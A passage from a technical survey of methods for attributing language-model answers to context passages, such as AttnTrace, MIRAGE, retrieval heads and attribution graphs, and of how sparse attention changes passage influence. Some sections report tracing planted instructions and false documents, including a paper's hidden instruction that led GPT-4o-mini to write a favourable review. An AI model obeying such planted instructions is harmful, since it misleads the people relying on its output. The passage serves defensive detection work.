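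AT2 learns from removals, so at best it predicts their results. If random deletions damage neighbouring sentences, the coefficients will partly reflect that damage.

### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of average attention. Wang also led the work on TracLLM, so the comparison below is with the group's earlier system.

Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage can underrate the passage, because attention concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops. AttnTrace suggests that the model may use these tokens to collect information about the sentence. The weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, and they lower the average when a passage has many unimportant tokens. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

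Duplicates also split attention. If several tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so neither of two such tokens can get more than half. The paper proves an extension of this limit to tokens with similar keys. In an experiment, the highest weight on any planted text fell as the number of planted texts rose. In the lawyer's file, the letter and the memo would split attention in this way.

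AttnTrace reduces the competition by running the model on random parts of the context:

1. Draw a random 40% of the passages.
2. Run the model on these passages and the recorded answer, and give each passage the average attention of its top five tokens.
3. Repeat this 30 times.
4. Add up each passage's scores, counting zero when it was absent, and divide by 30.

About 60% of the subsets that contain the letter lack the memo, and in those the letter can receive the attention that the two would otherwise share. The 30 runs together process as much text as 12 runs over the whole file.

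The last step also adds some noise, because a passage's score depends on how often it is drawn. A passage appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, but one that happens to be drawn 15 times gets a score 50% higher than an equally important one drawn 10 times. An auditor could avoid this by dividing each passage's score by the number of times it appeared.

The table below shows precision and seconds per answer for Llama-3.1-8B. MuSiQue contained planted instructions, and the other two datasets contained planted false documents. Each method reported five passages.

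| Method | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 8.8 s | 0.11 / 1.7 s | 0.33 / 1.6 s |
| Average attention | 0.77 / 2.1 s | 0.87 / 0.8 s | 0.75 / 0.8 s |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 2.6 s | 0.66 / 1.7 s | 0.66 / 1.5 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 4.2 s | 0.87 / 1.8 s | 0.77 / 2.1 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 404 s | 0.89 / 144 s | 0.80 / 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 22 s | 0.96 / 8.5 s | 0.95 / 8.1 s |

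AttnTrace was more precise than TracLLM on all three datasets and 17 to 19 times faster. Its recall was also higher on MuSiQue (0.81 vs. 0.77) and HotpotQA (0.95 vs. 0.80). For planted instructions, testing each passage alone was nearly as precise as AttnTrace and five times faster. AttnTrace's advantage is larger for documents that make a false claim without ordering the model to repeat it.

AT2 did worse than plain average attention on the false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads differ between tasks, which conflicts with the finding that AT2's coefficients transfer well. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether scores predicted the effect of removing parts of ordinary texts, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether the five highest-scoring passages included all the planted ones.

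When two planted texts produced the wrong answer only in combination, AttnTrace and TracLLM both had a recall of 0.98 for planted instructions. For false documents, AttnTrace's recall was 0.99, compared with 0.91 for TracLLM. Both methods had a precision of about 0.4, which is close to the highest possible for a method that reports five passages when two are planted.

The method needs access to attention weights, which hosted models don't provide. Wang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B trace answers written by other models. For GPT-5's answers, with three instructions planted in each text, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.92. Removing the reported passages cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They also traced a favourable review that GPT-4o-mini had written of an 18,350-word research paper this way. The paper contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and AttnTrace took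 36 seconds to rank the passage with that instruction first.

This works when both models respond to the same conspicuous text. For an ordinary contract question, Llama might take the date from the letter while the hosted model takes it from the memo. Llama's attention would then point to the letter, even though the hosted model used the memo.

### MIRAGE: gradients for selected words

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-stage method called MIRAGE. Most words in an answer would be the same without the documents, so MIRAGE tries to find sources only for those that would change.

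MIRAGE first computes the model's distribution over the next token with and without the documents, keeping the earlier part of the answer in place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions measures how much the documents mattered for that token. MIRAGE selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the mean. Suppose the lawyer's model wrote "The supply contract ended on 31 March 2025", but without the file it would have guessed 31 December 2024. If the eight words, treated as single tokens, have divergences of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 3.0 and 2.0, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 1.07. The threshold is therefore 1.77, and MIRAGE selects "March" and "2025".

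For each selected token, MIRAGE then finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents, here "December" in place of "March". With the documents restored, it calculates

score of context token j = length of the gradient of [p("March") − p("December")] with respect to token j's embedding

The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring context tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

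The method requires two forward passes and one backward pass for each selected token, so two backward passes in this example. Backward passes take longer than forward passes and need much more memory, which makes the method computationally demanding for a file of 131,072 tokens.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. The two agreed in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after the researchers set MIRAGE's threshold using 142 annotated examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document supports a statement reached 84.2% with the help of machine translation. The researchers also tested long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the model Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 and the model's own citations scored 30.6. For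 LLaMA 2, the difference was small, 27.6 to 26.0.

The human annotators, and the support-checking model for the long answers, judged only support, not influence.

The method uses the length of a gradient, which, like ARC-JSD's divergence, has no sign, so in the contract case the email with the wrong date can outrank the letter. Its threshold is also relative to the other tokens in the answer, so one divergence could pass even if all of them are tiny, as might happen when the model answers from memory. An auditor should check how large the divergences are before trusting the citations.

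The gradient method that did poorly in the AttnTrace comparison was simpler than MIRAGE and lacked its token selection and its contrast between two words. The poor results still suggest caution with long contexts, because MIRAGE's long-answer test gave the model only five retrieved documents.

### Retrieval heads

A few attention heads specialize in fetching text from the context. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) named them retrieval heads and introduced a way of detecting them. The test hides a short statement, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. A head copies a token if the model generates a token from the needle while that head gives its highest weight to the same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is

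retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the needle

If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies six of them, the score is 0.6. Across the models tested, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Models mostly kept the same retrieval heads after further training.

This score rewards only word-for-word copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention from the question to the relevant documents instead:

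query-focused score of a head = (1/|q|) · Σ over question tokens Σ over tokens in relevant documents of attention weight

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. They averaged this score over 70 realistic questions whose relevant documents they knew, and took the heads with the highest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Disabling the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the copying heads did much less damage.

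Zhang and colleagues rank passages for a new question by averaging the attention of the best 16 heads, or 32 in a model with 70 billion parameters. They subtract the attention the same heads give when the question is "N/A", which corrects for passages that attract attention whatever the user asks. In tests on long chat histories with Llama-3.1-8B, the ten highest-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% for a similar method that used all heads.

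This ranking uses only the documents and the question, so it would be the same whether the lawyer's model answered "31 March 2025" or "30 June 2025". We can use it to choose passages to test, but not to explain why the model gave one date rather than the other.

A fixed list of heads can also miss changes in which heads the model uses as it generates an answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, checked which heads copied from the needle at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% copied at both. Disabling the heads active at each token made the model fail the needle test almost every time, while disabling the same number from the fixed list hurt it much less.

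In Lin and colleagues' data, a fixed list of 100 heads must have contained nearly all the active heads, although they also conclude that even a longer fixed list leaves most active heads out. The similarity between the list and the active heads was 0.124. It could have averaged only 0.13 even if the list had contained every active head, because 13 heads are 13% of 100. An auditor could therefore record about 100 heads and check at each token which of them are copying.

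A single head can nevertheless be enough to produce good citations. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, chooses one head in advance by checking which one most reliably points to the source sentence closest in meaning to each clause of an answer. During an audit, it works as follows:

1. Average the head's attention over all tokens of a clause and rescale it to total one over the document.
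2. Add up the attention inside each source sentence.
3. Subtract the normalized entropy, which is 0 if one sentence has all the attention and 1 if all sentences have equal shares, from the largest share.
4. If the result is above −0.7, cite every sentence with more than half the largest share. Otherwise cite nothing.

If four sentences have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.79 and the result is 0.6 − 0.79 = −0.19, so the method cites the first sentence. If the four shares are equal, the result is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the method cites nothing.

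Reading the citations needs no extra run if the software saves that head's attention while the model answers. Reported F1 scores ranged from 82.7 to 86.4 on four models. For one of them, averaging the ten best heads instead of using one lowered the score from 82.7 to 81.2. GPT-4o judged only whether these citations supported the answer. A clause has many tokens, and the head has to point to the right sentence for only some of them, which may be why one fixed head works here even though the copying heads keep changing. The scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the submission's limitations section describes a different project.

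*Attr-Kit* (Sundaresan, Gupta and Mahapatra, 2026) compared several internal signals, including a new one called Value Flow, which identified supporting passages 1.4 times as accurately on average as citations written by the same model. The paper also found that every signal it tested contained enough information for nearly perfect attribution, but this is an upper limit, estimated by choosing the best subset of the signal.

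### Following influence through a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write hundreds of sentences before they answer, and the answer then depends mostly on those sentences. AT2 can score these sentences as sources, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion parameters. But if the lawyer's model wrote "The letter ends the contract on 31 March 2025" early in its reasoning, a high score for that sentence doesn't show the lawyer which passage in the letter it came from.

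*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this influence back to the prompt with a method called CAGE. CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how strongly each earlier sentence affected each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to one. The sentences then form a graph, with links from earlier sentences to later ones.

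To find the total influence of a prompt sentence, CAGE multiplies the link weights along each path to the answer and adds up the products. Suppose 90% of the influence on the reasoning sentence comes from the letter and 10% from the memo, while the final answer gets 80% from the reasoning sentence, 10% directly from the letter and 10% from the invoice. The letter's total is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, the memo's is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the invoice's is 0.10. Counting only direct influence would give the letter and the invoice 0.10 each.

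For a long text, one matrix calculation covers all the paths:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A is the table of direct links and I is the identity matrix. The powers of A count paths with one link, two links, three links and so on. The series ends because links only lead forward.

Most of the compute goes to finding the direct links. To find them by leave-one-out for the lawyer's 1,024 passages and a 200-sentence response, the auditor needs about 1,224 forward passes: one with everything present, 1,024 that each omit a different passage, and 199 that each omit a different earlier sentence of the response. Each pass gives the probabilities of all later sentences. Attention weights could supply the links in a single pass, but with the weaknesses described above.

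Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. For mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the influence was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. With leave-one-out on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, coverage rose from 26% to 44%, which still left most necessary sentences uncovered. An equal share is also a questionable target, because a model may rely on one necessary sentence more than another. In removal tests on mathematics problems, long questions and lists of facts, CAGE's rankings did better than direct scores in every reported comparison.

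Its simplifications can mislead an auditor. Setting negative scores to zero hides the email's influence if the email made the correct date less likely. Rescaling the scores to total one always gives the prompt all the credit, even for a sentence the model wrote from memory. An auditor should therefore check how much the unscaled probabilities changed before building a graph. The auditor also needs the reasoning text. If the chat software discarded it and nobody logged it, the graph cannot connect the answer with the file.

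### What selection does to attention scores

The tests of AT2, AttnTrace and MIRAGE all read signals from models without an indexer. In a model with sparse attention, the softmax covers only the selected tokens, which changes the weights. If the selected tokens would have held a share S of the attention in a dense layer with the same queries and keys, then

weight after selection = dense weight / S

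If the selected tokens held half the dense attention, a token's weight of 0.02 doubles to 0.04 after selection, although neither the token nor the model's query has changed. An unselected token gets no score. In the case study by Zan and colleagues, the selected tokens held 95% to 98% of the dense attention, so their weights would rise by only 2% to 5%.

For a given query, selection doesn't change how the selected tokens rank by attention weight within one head, but it can change their ranking when an auditor combines heads. Suppose one head gives the letter a dense weight of 0.02, and its selected tokens hold half of its dense attention. Another head gives the memo 0.03, and its selected tokens hold 95%. After selection, the letter's weight rises to 0.04 and the memo's only to about 0.032, so the letter ranks above the memo.

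The deletion formula also gives the effect of selection if we treat the unselected tokens as one token with weight 1 − S. Dropping them changes the head's output by (1 − S)/S times the difference between the original output and their average value. That factor is 1 when S is 0.5, and about 0.05 when S is 0.95.

An auditor can avoid the rescaling by using the raw scores from before the softmax, which don't depend on which other tokens are included. In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that the softmax hides meaningful differences between moderately relevant tokens. They compare the raw scores that the answer's tokens give to the prompt with those they give to the answer itself, and report that this made attribution 2% to 3% more accurate with only 2% of the heads. In a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which keeps its whole cache, an auditor could also compute raw scores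 for unselected tokens without changing the run. A high score would mean that the layer might have read the token if the indexer had picked it, but not that the token influenced the answer.

Methods based on attention weights, including AT2, AttnTrace and citations from retrieval heads, can rank only the selected tokens in a sparse run. Unlike removal methods, they need a second run with dense attention to score every passage. AT2's coefficients should also come from the same kind of run, sparse or dense, as the attention weights, because selection rescales some heads more than others. MIRAGE can compare the sparse model's outputs with and without the documents, but its second stage relies on gradients. An unselected token can have a gradient only through other tokens that attend to it, and no gradient passes through the selection itself because its cutoff is hard. An attribution graph has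 the same limits as the method used to compute its links.

If an auditor runs AttnTrace with sparse attention, it could give a high score to a passage that the layer didn't select in the original run. Each subset contains 40% of the file, about 52,400 tokens, but the layer still selects 2,048 tokens. It therefore selects 3.9% of the text instead of 1.6%, so a passage that missed the cutoff in the full file could pass it in a subset.

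A dense run shows how the same model would process the file if every layer could read every token. The tokens' states can differ from those in the original run from the first layer on. V3.2 was also trained for a long time with selection switched on, so it no longer normally runs with dense attention. If the original run skipped the letter and took the date from the memo, the model might read both in a dense run and give the letter more weight, and AttnTrace would identify the letter as the main source. The auditor would have to change the date in each document separately and run the sparse model with its recorded selections to find out which one the original answer depended on.

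## Measuring how sparse attention changes a passage's influence

When a system uses a selector, an auditor who removes a passage can either keep the rest of the selection fixed or rerun the selector. Rerunning it may replace the removed passage with another, as the contract case showed, so the two tests can give opposite results.

### Fixed and repeated selection

Suppose the lawyer's system has a selector that passes two passages to the model. In the original run, it picked the letter (A) and the email with the wrong date (C). The log-probabilities from the leave-one-out example still apply, because the invoice has no effect on the answer.

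| Test | What the model reads | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | A and C | −0.5 |
| A removed, selection fixed | C | −4.0 |
| A removed, selector runs again | B and C | −0.5 |

Removing the letter while keeping the rest of the selection fixed lowers the probability of the answer from 61% to 2%, so the answer in this run depended on the letter. When the selector runs again without the letter, it picks the memo instead, and the answer doesn't change. An auditor can use the first result to trace where the date came from, while an engineer can use the second to check whether the system would still work if the letter went missing.

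A rerun is harder to interpret for the email. If the auditor removes the email and the memo takes its place, the right date becomes more probable both because the wrong date is gone and because a second document now gives the right one. The rerun measures only the combined effect. Keeping the selection fixed avoids this, but it leaves the model with one passage instead of two. The auditor can fill the gap with neutral text of the same length.

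Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use*, measured how much it can matter whether a search is rerun after the entries it draws on are edited. Their system searches a memory of rules and solved problems and gives the results to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They repaired some entries in one version of the memory, corrupted them in another, and compared accuracy with that of the unedited memory. When the search was rerun on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems, it returned the same entries in only about 1% of cases, and accuracy was 3.0 points lower with the repaired memory than with the unedited one. With the original search results held fixed, accuracy with the repaired memory was 1.5 points higher.

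The difference between repaired and corrupted entries was more stable on ASDiv, where repair scored 1.2 points higher in the reruns and 1.3 points higher with fixed results. On the MultiArith problems, repair scored 1.1 points lower in the reruns but 0.6 points higher with fixed results. These are small effects in a very small model, but they show that a rerun can reverse the apparent effect of an edit.

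For agents that search several times, an intermediate option is to delete a passage and let the agent continue with new searches. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tested this by deleting one of the ten documents an agent had just received and leaving its place empty. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the party. If an auditor deleted the passage but replayed the later search results from the log, the agent would still receive the document about the party, and the test would miss the first passage's influence.

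On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored each document the agent read by combining the changes that deleting it caused in the final answer, the next search results and the number of turns. By this measure, 35.7% of the documents helped the run but didn't help a model given only the document and the question. Because any score above zero counted as help, the figure probably includes documents whose deletion changed the next search by chance.

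### Replaying forced selections

Developers usually judge sparse attention by average accuracy. For example, *OpenAttention* (2026) describes a method that reads 3% of the context and stays within 0.7 points of dense attention at every length tested, from 16,000 to 96,000 tokens. An average can hide changes in individual answers. If sparse attention corrects five answers and spoils five others, the score stays the same even though some passages' influence has changed.

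Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such changes directly in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They kept the text the same and forced the model to read different parts of it. Their selector was *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025), with blocks of 128 tokens. It scores the blocks and skips any block whose highest score is below a threshold. An operator sets the thresholds in advance using sample texts, separately for each layer, head and position.

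They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on two tasks. SCBench-KV asks for the value that belongs to a given key in a long list, and SciFact asks whether scientific evidence supports a claim. For each of 58 to 100 questions that a model answered correctly, they forced it to read either the correct evidence or misleading evidence, and computed the margin of the wrong answer:

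margin = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

The table shows how much higher the margin was with the misleading evidence. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | SCBench-KV, 25% discarded | SCBench-KV, 50% discarded | SciFact, 25% discarded | SciFact, 50% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005* | 0.068 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.074 | −0.136* | −0.079* |
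| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.112 | 0.128 | 1.550 | 1.827 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.087 | 0.047 | 2.078 | 1.635 |

The effect was clearly positive in 13 of the 16 settings and clearly negative in none. Its size varied widely. A difference of 2.078 makes the wrong answer eight times as likely relative to the right one, while 0.022 makes it 2% more likely. The experiment measured margins, although the paper's abstract describes these 13 results as changed output decisions. A change of 2% would rarely alter an answer. As a control, Ren and colleagues replayed each model's own selection, and the predicted answer never changed.

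This experiment shows that the models use the text they are forced to read. Misleading evidence would also sway a model with dense attention, so Ren and colleagues needed a dense baseline to find out what sparse attention adds.

### Matched cards and a dense baseline

Each prompt in this comparison contained three short texts, called cards, of 128 tokens each, the size of one block. The filler card repeated a single whitespace token. The correct card replaced one of those tokens with the label of the right answer, and the misleading card replaced the same token with the label of a wrong answer. Each possible answer received each label in turn, in case a model was biased towards a particular label.

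The measurement works as follows:

1. Run the sparse model and record which blocks the last token of the prompt reads in each layer and head.
2. Build a fixed set of blocks, one fewer than the model read, that includes the question and instructions but none of the cards.
3. Add the misleading card to this set and run the model, then do the same with the filler card. The difference between the two margins is the sparse effect of the misleading label.
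4. Let the model read every block, once with the misleading label in place and once with filler instead of the label. The difference is the dense effect.
5. Subtract the dense effect from the sparse effect.

A positive result means the misleading label had more influence under sparse attention. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurement for all six orders of the three cards and averaged the results, so that no card had an advantage from its position.

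In the contract case, the model reads both the letter and the memo under dense attention, and removing the letter has an effect of 0.1. With the selection fixed at the letter and the email, removing the letter has an effect of 3.5. The difference is +3.4, so the letter is far more influential under sparse attention, because the selector dropped the memo that could have replaced it. If the selector runs again after the letter is removed, the letter's effect is zero and the difference is −0.1.

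### Results at three levels of sparsity

Ren and colleagues ran the card test on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 questions in each setting. The table gives the sparse effect minus the dense effect, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and task | 25% discarded | 50% discarded | 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SCBench-KV | −0.31 (−0.41 to −0.22) | +0.16 (0.06 to 0.25) | +0.93 (0.81 to 1.04) |
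| Llama, SCBench-KV | −0.73 (−0.77 to −0.70) | −0.70 (−0.74 to −0.66) | −0.60 (−0.64 to −0.56) |
| Qwen3, SciFact | +0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.02) |
| Llama, SciFact | −0.53 (−0.60 to −0.46) | −0.46 (−0.55 to −0.38) | −0.29 (−0.41 to −0.17) |

For Qwen3 on SCBench-KV, the misleading label had less influence than under dense attention when the selector discarded a quarter of the blocks, but more when it discarded half or three quarters. At +0.93, the label shifts the odds towards the wrong answer 2.5 times as much as in the dense run. Ren and colleagues also report the opposite reversal for Qwen3 on SciFact, but it is uncertain because the last two intervals include zero. They write twice that values became more positive in every setting as the selector discarded more text, but their table shows this for only three of the four settings.

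They repeated the test with real evidence on the cards, using 16 questions per setting and discarding 25% or 50% of the blocks. All eight differences were negative, from −0.36 to −2.15, and seven of the intervals excluded zero. So the misleading evidence had less influence under sparse attention, even for Qwen3 on SciFact, where the one-token card had gained influence at 25%. A result for one kind of passage may not apply to another.

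Ren and colleagues also recorded how often the selector picked each one-token card when they didn't force its choice. These figures combine the runs that discarded 25% with those that discarded 50%, so a random choice would keep each card about 62.5% of the time.

| Model and task | Correct card | Misleading card | Filler card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SCBench-KV | 75.8% | 75.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama, SCBench-KV | 75.0% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
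| Qwen3, SciFact | 78.1% | 78.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama, SciFact | 79.2% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

The selector picked labelled cards more often than filler but did not distinguish the right label from the wrong one. Ren and colleagues conclude that it recognizes meaningful content. The test can't establish this, because only the labelled cards contain a token that isn't whitespace. The selector might have picked cards with an irrelevant word just as often.

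In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues tested KV eviction on 100 SciFact questions with real misleading passages. They compared how often the passages misled the model with and without eviction, using two methods, Expected Attention and SnapKV, each at 25% and 50% compression. Eviction lowered the rate by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 10.0 to 16.4 points for Qwen3-8B, and the intervals for all eight reductions excluded zero.

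This result alone doesn't show that eviction defends against false documents, because a model that loses part of its cache might use all evidence less. We would need the same measurement for correct passages to tell. Eviction can also affect some text more than other text. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that it removed a larger share of some instructions than of others, and that models often ignored the instructions that lost the most.

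### How far the evidence goes

Ren and colleagues explain their results with two opposing processes. In signal concentration, the informative blocks that the selector keeps gain influence. In integration loss, discarding blocks cuts the attention connections that carry information between blocks. They argue that the share of discarded text determines which process has the larger effect.

The experiments support this explanation less well than Ren and colleagues suggest. Before analysing the data, they specified three tests for effects in the same direction across settings. None was significant (p = 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541). They attribute this to positive and negative effects cancelling out, and treat it as support for measuring each setting separately. But the eight values in their table for 25% and 50% average −0.29, and the intervals are so narrow that a two-sided test should have detected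 an average of that size. One-sided tests for positive effects could produce a p-value as high as 0.995, but then cancellation wouldn't be the reason for the null result.

They then ran 32 exploratory tests on separate settings and labels, and 31 were significant after a correction for the number of tests. These tests checked whether the cards influenced the answer in the sparse run, not whether that influence differed from the influence in the dense run, so the evidence for the claim about sparse attention comes from the intervals in the table above.

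The comparison is also flawed because the two runs don't make the same change. In the dense run, the correct card stays visible while the auditor edits the misleading one. In the sparse run, the fixed set of blocks excludes the correct card, so the model sees the misleading card without it. Hiding the correct card could explain part of the difference between the runs, just as the letter gained influence when the selector dropped the memo.

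The misleading label also stays in the prompt during both sparse measurements, and the selection applies to the prompt's last token. If earlier tokens can still attend to the card, they can carry information about the label in both measurements, and the subtraction removes that part of its influence. The dense run replaces the label in the text, so its result includes influence through every route. This mismatch would make the sparse effect look smaller than it is.

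Ren and colleagues argue that the two procedures agree when the model discards nothing, with an average discrepancy of 0.044. But a model that reads every block reads both the misleading card and the filler card, whichever one the auditor adds to the selection, so the sparse procedure would measure an effect of zero. The 0.044 comes from comparing two programs that compute dense attention, which is a useful check on the software but doesn't show that the procedures are equivalent. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two programs produced the dense baseline. A discrepancy of 0.044 is small relative to a difference of 0.93, but it is more than half of 0.08.

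An auditor can avoid most of these problems by making the same edit in both runs. In the lawyer's file, the auditor would replace the date in the email with neutral text of equal length, then measure how much the answer changes, once with dense attention and once with sparse attention using its recorded selections. Measuring a third time with the selector rerun would show how much of the email's influence depends on what the selector picks in its place.

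The selection rates don't explain the differences either. In the forced runs, the model always reads the card under test, however often the selector would have picked it. The rates are even evidence against the proposed explanation. For Qwen3 on SCBench-KV, the selector picked the labelled card 99.4% of the time when it discarded a quarter of the blocks. The combined figure is about 76%, so if both levels have equal weight, the rate was about 52% when it discarded half, which is close to chance. Yet compared with the dense run, the label had less influence when the selector discarded a quarter of the blocks and more when it discarded half.

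Rescaled attention weights might be a simpler explanation for the upward trend in three of the four settings. Selection rescales the weights, so a card gains weight as the model discards more of the other text. *MomentKV* (2026) points out that KV eviction methods have the same effect. Ren and colleagues did not test whether this rescaling explains their results.

Their evidence for integration loss comes from an experiment with Qwen3 on SCBench-KV, using dense attention. They blocked all attention between the misleading card and the rest of the prompt, in both directions. The label's effect fell from 4.48 to zero in all 1,536 combinations of question, label assignment and card order. This was guaranteed, because a card cannot influence the answer if no other token can attend to it. The result confirms that the software blocked the connections, but it can't show why losing only some of them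 would weaken a signal.

Ren and colleagues also describe a steady decline in the label's influence, from 4.48 with dense attention to 4.09 with a quarter of the blocks discarded and zero with the card isolated. But for the same model and task, the influence was above the dense level when the selector discarded half or three quarters of the blocks, so the decline isn't steady. The values also disagree with the main table, which lists the change from 4.48 to 4.09 as −0.31 instead of −0.39. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, although −0.39 lies within the interval for that setting.

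*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) examines partial loss by distinguishing whether the cache still holds a token, whether the model can reach it through attention, and whether the model uses it. In tests with Llama and Qwen models on artificial texts, hallucinations rose sharply near 90% compression, as tokens needed for the answer disappeared from every head. Performance sometimes dropped even when the tokens survived, which Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute to too many heads focusing on the same tokens. These results fit the idea that lost connections can hurt performance, but they are correlations and don't establish cause.

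It is also uncertain how far Ren and colleagues' results apply to large models with built-in selectors. Their models were trained with dense attention and made sparse afterwards. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama-3-8B model with top-k selection improved its performance when it later used top-k selection to generate text. Ren and colleagues' models also read at least a quarter of the blocks, whereas a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 would read only 1.6% of the lawyer's file.

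The effect of sparse attention also depends on model size. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) imposed sparse attention on 20 models during text generation. When the models could attend to only 2% of the context, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on difficult retrieval tasks fell from 60 to 38, while the 72-billion-parameter version stayed within three points of its score with full attention. Models that combine ordinary attention with linear or sliding-window layers lost almost no accuracy at any size. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy, so the influence of individual passages may still have changed in models whose scores barely moved.

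### Can discarding text improve an answer?

The discussion so far has treated the dense run as the standard. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, argue that reading everything can be worse. Irrelevant tokens take attention away from useful ones, which they call attention dilution. If a head reads U useful tokens and D distractors whose attention scores are at most g below the highest score of a useful token, then

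share of attention on distractors ≥ x / (1 + x), where x = e^(−g) · D / U

Suppose ten tokens in the termination letter are useful, and 1,000 distractor tokens elsewhere in the file have scores no more than 2 below the best of those ten. Then x is 0.135 × 100 = 13.5. Each distractor gets little attention, but together they get at least 93% of it, which leaves at most 7% for the letter.

Eviction reduces dilution if it removes a larger share of the distractors' weight than of the useful tokens' weight. In the example, if eviction keeps entries holding 90% of the useful weight and 10% of the distractors' weight, the letter's share rises from 7% to 40%. By this argument, a passage can gain influence under sparse attention because the selector works well.

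Bui and colleagues built an eviction method, DBTrimKV, on this idea. Small added networks predict how long each cache entry will stay useful, and the entries of all layers and heads compete for a single memory budget. On seven tests of image and video reasoning with a budget of 512 entries per head, DBTrimKV averaged 104% of the full cache's performance, while SnapKV, which ranks entries by recent attention, averaged 53%. The gain therefore came from which entries the method kept, not from eviction itself.

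The evidence is weaker for long texts. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, DBTrimKV scored 31.44% (83 of 264 correct) and the full cache scored 28.79% (76 correct), a difference of seven questions. Two other trained eviction methods scored below the full cache.

The comparison with the full cache also isn't quite even. Bui and colleagues trained the added networks partly to make correct text more probable. They used training data released with the benchmark for the image dialogue test, and 5,117 examples of the same task for a test of finding facts in long texts. The full-cache model had no such training, which may account for some of the gain. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters.

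Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026), in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, emphasize the opposite risk. They asked a model to add up a list of numbers and deleted one token's entry from its KV cache. The error rose sharply when the token belonged to a number in the list, and much less when the token was irrelevant. A selector that keeps a fixed number of tokens also failed as the list grew, because the sum required every number in it. In the lawyer's file, such a selector might work well for a question about the contract's end date but fail for one about the total of all the invoices.

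The number of tokens a model needs can also change within one answer. Dehghankar and Asudeh found that attention spread over many tokens when a model planned its next steps or backtracked, and narrowed during calculations. They therefore propose retrieving every token above a score threshold. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a related method, top-p selection, which adds tokens until they account for a set share of the attention. Top-p selection was more accurate than selecting a fixed number of tokens on reasoning and long-context tasks.

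Both approaches still rank tokens by attention, which limits how well they can filter out the email with the wrong date. The email is about the same contract as the letter and also gives an end date, so its tokens may score almost as high as the letter's. If the selector discards the invoices but keeps the letter and the email, the right and wrong dates both gain attention. Whether the answer improves depends on which date gains more influence, so an auditor has to measure each document's influence separately.

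## Auditing text and caches that have been compressed

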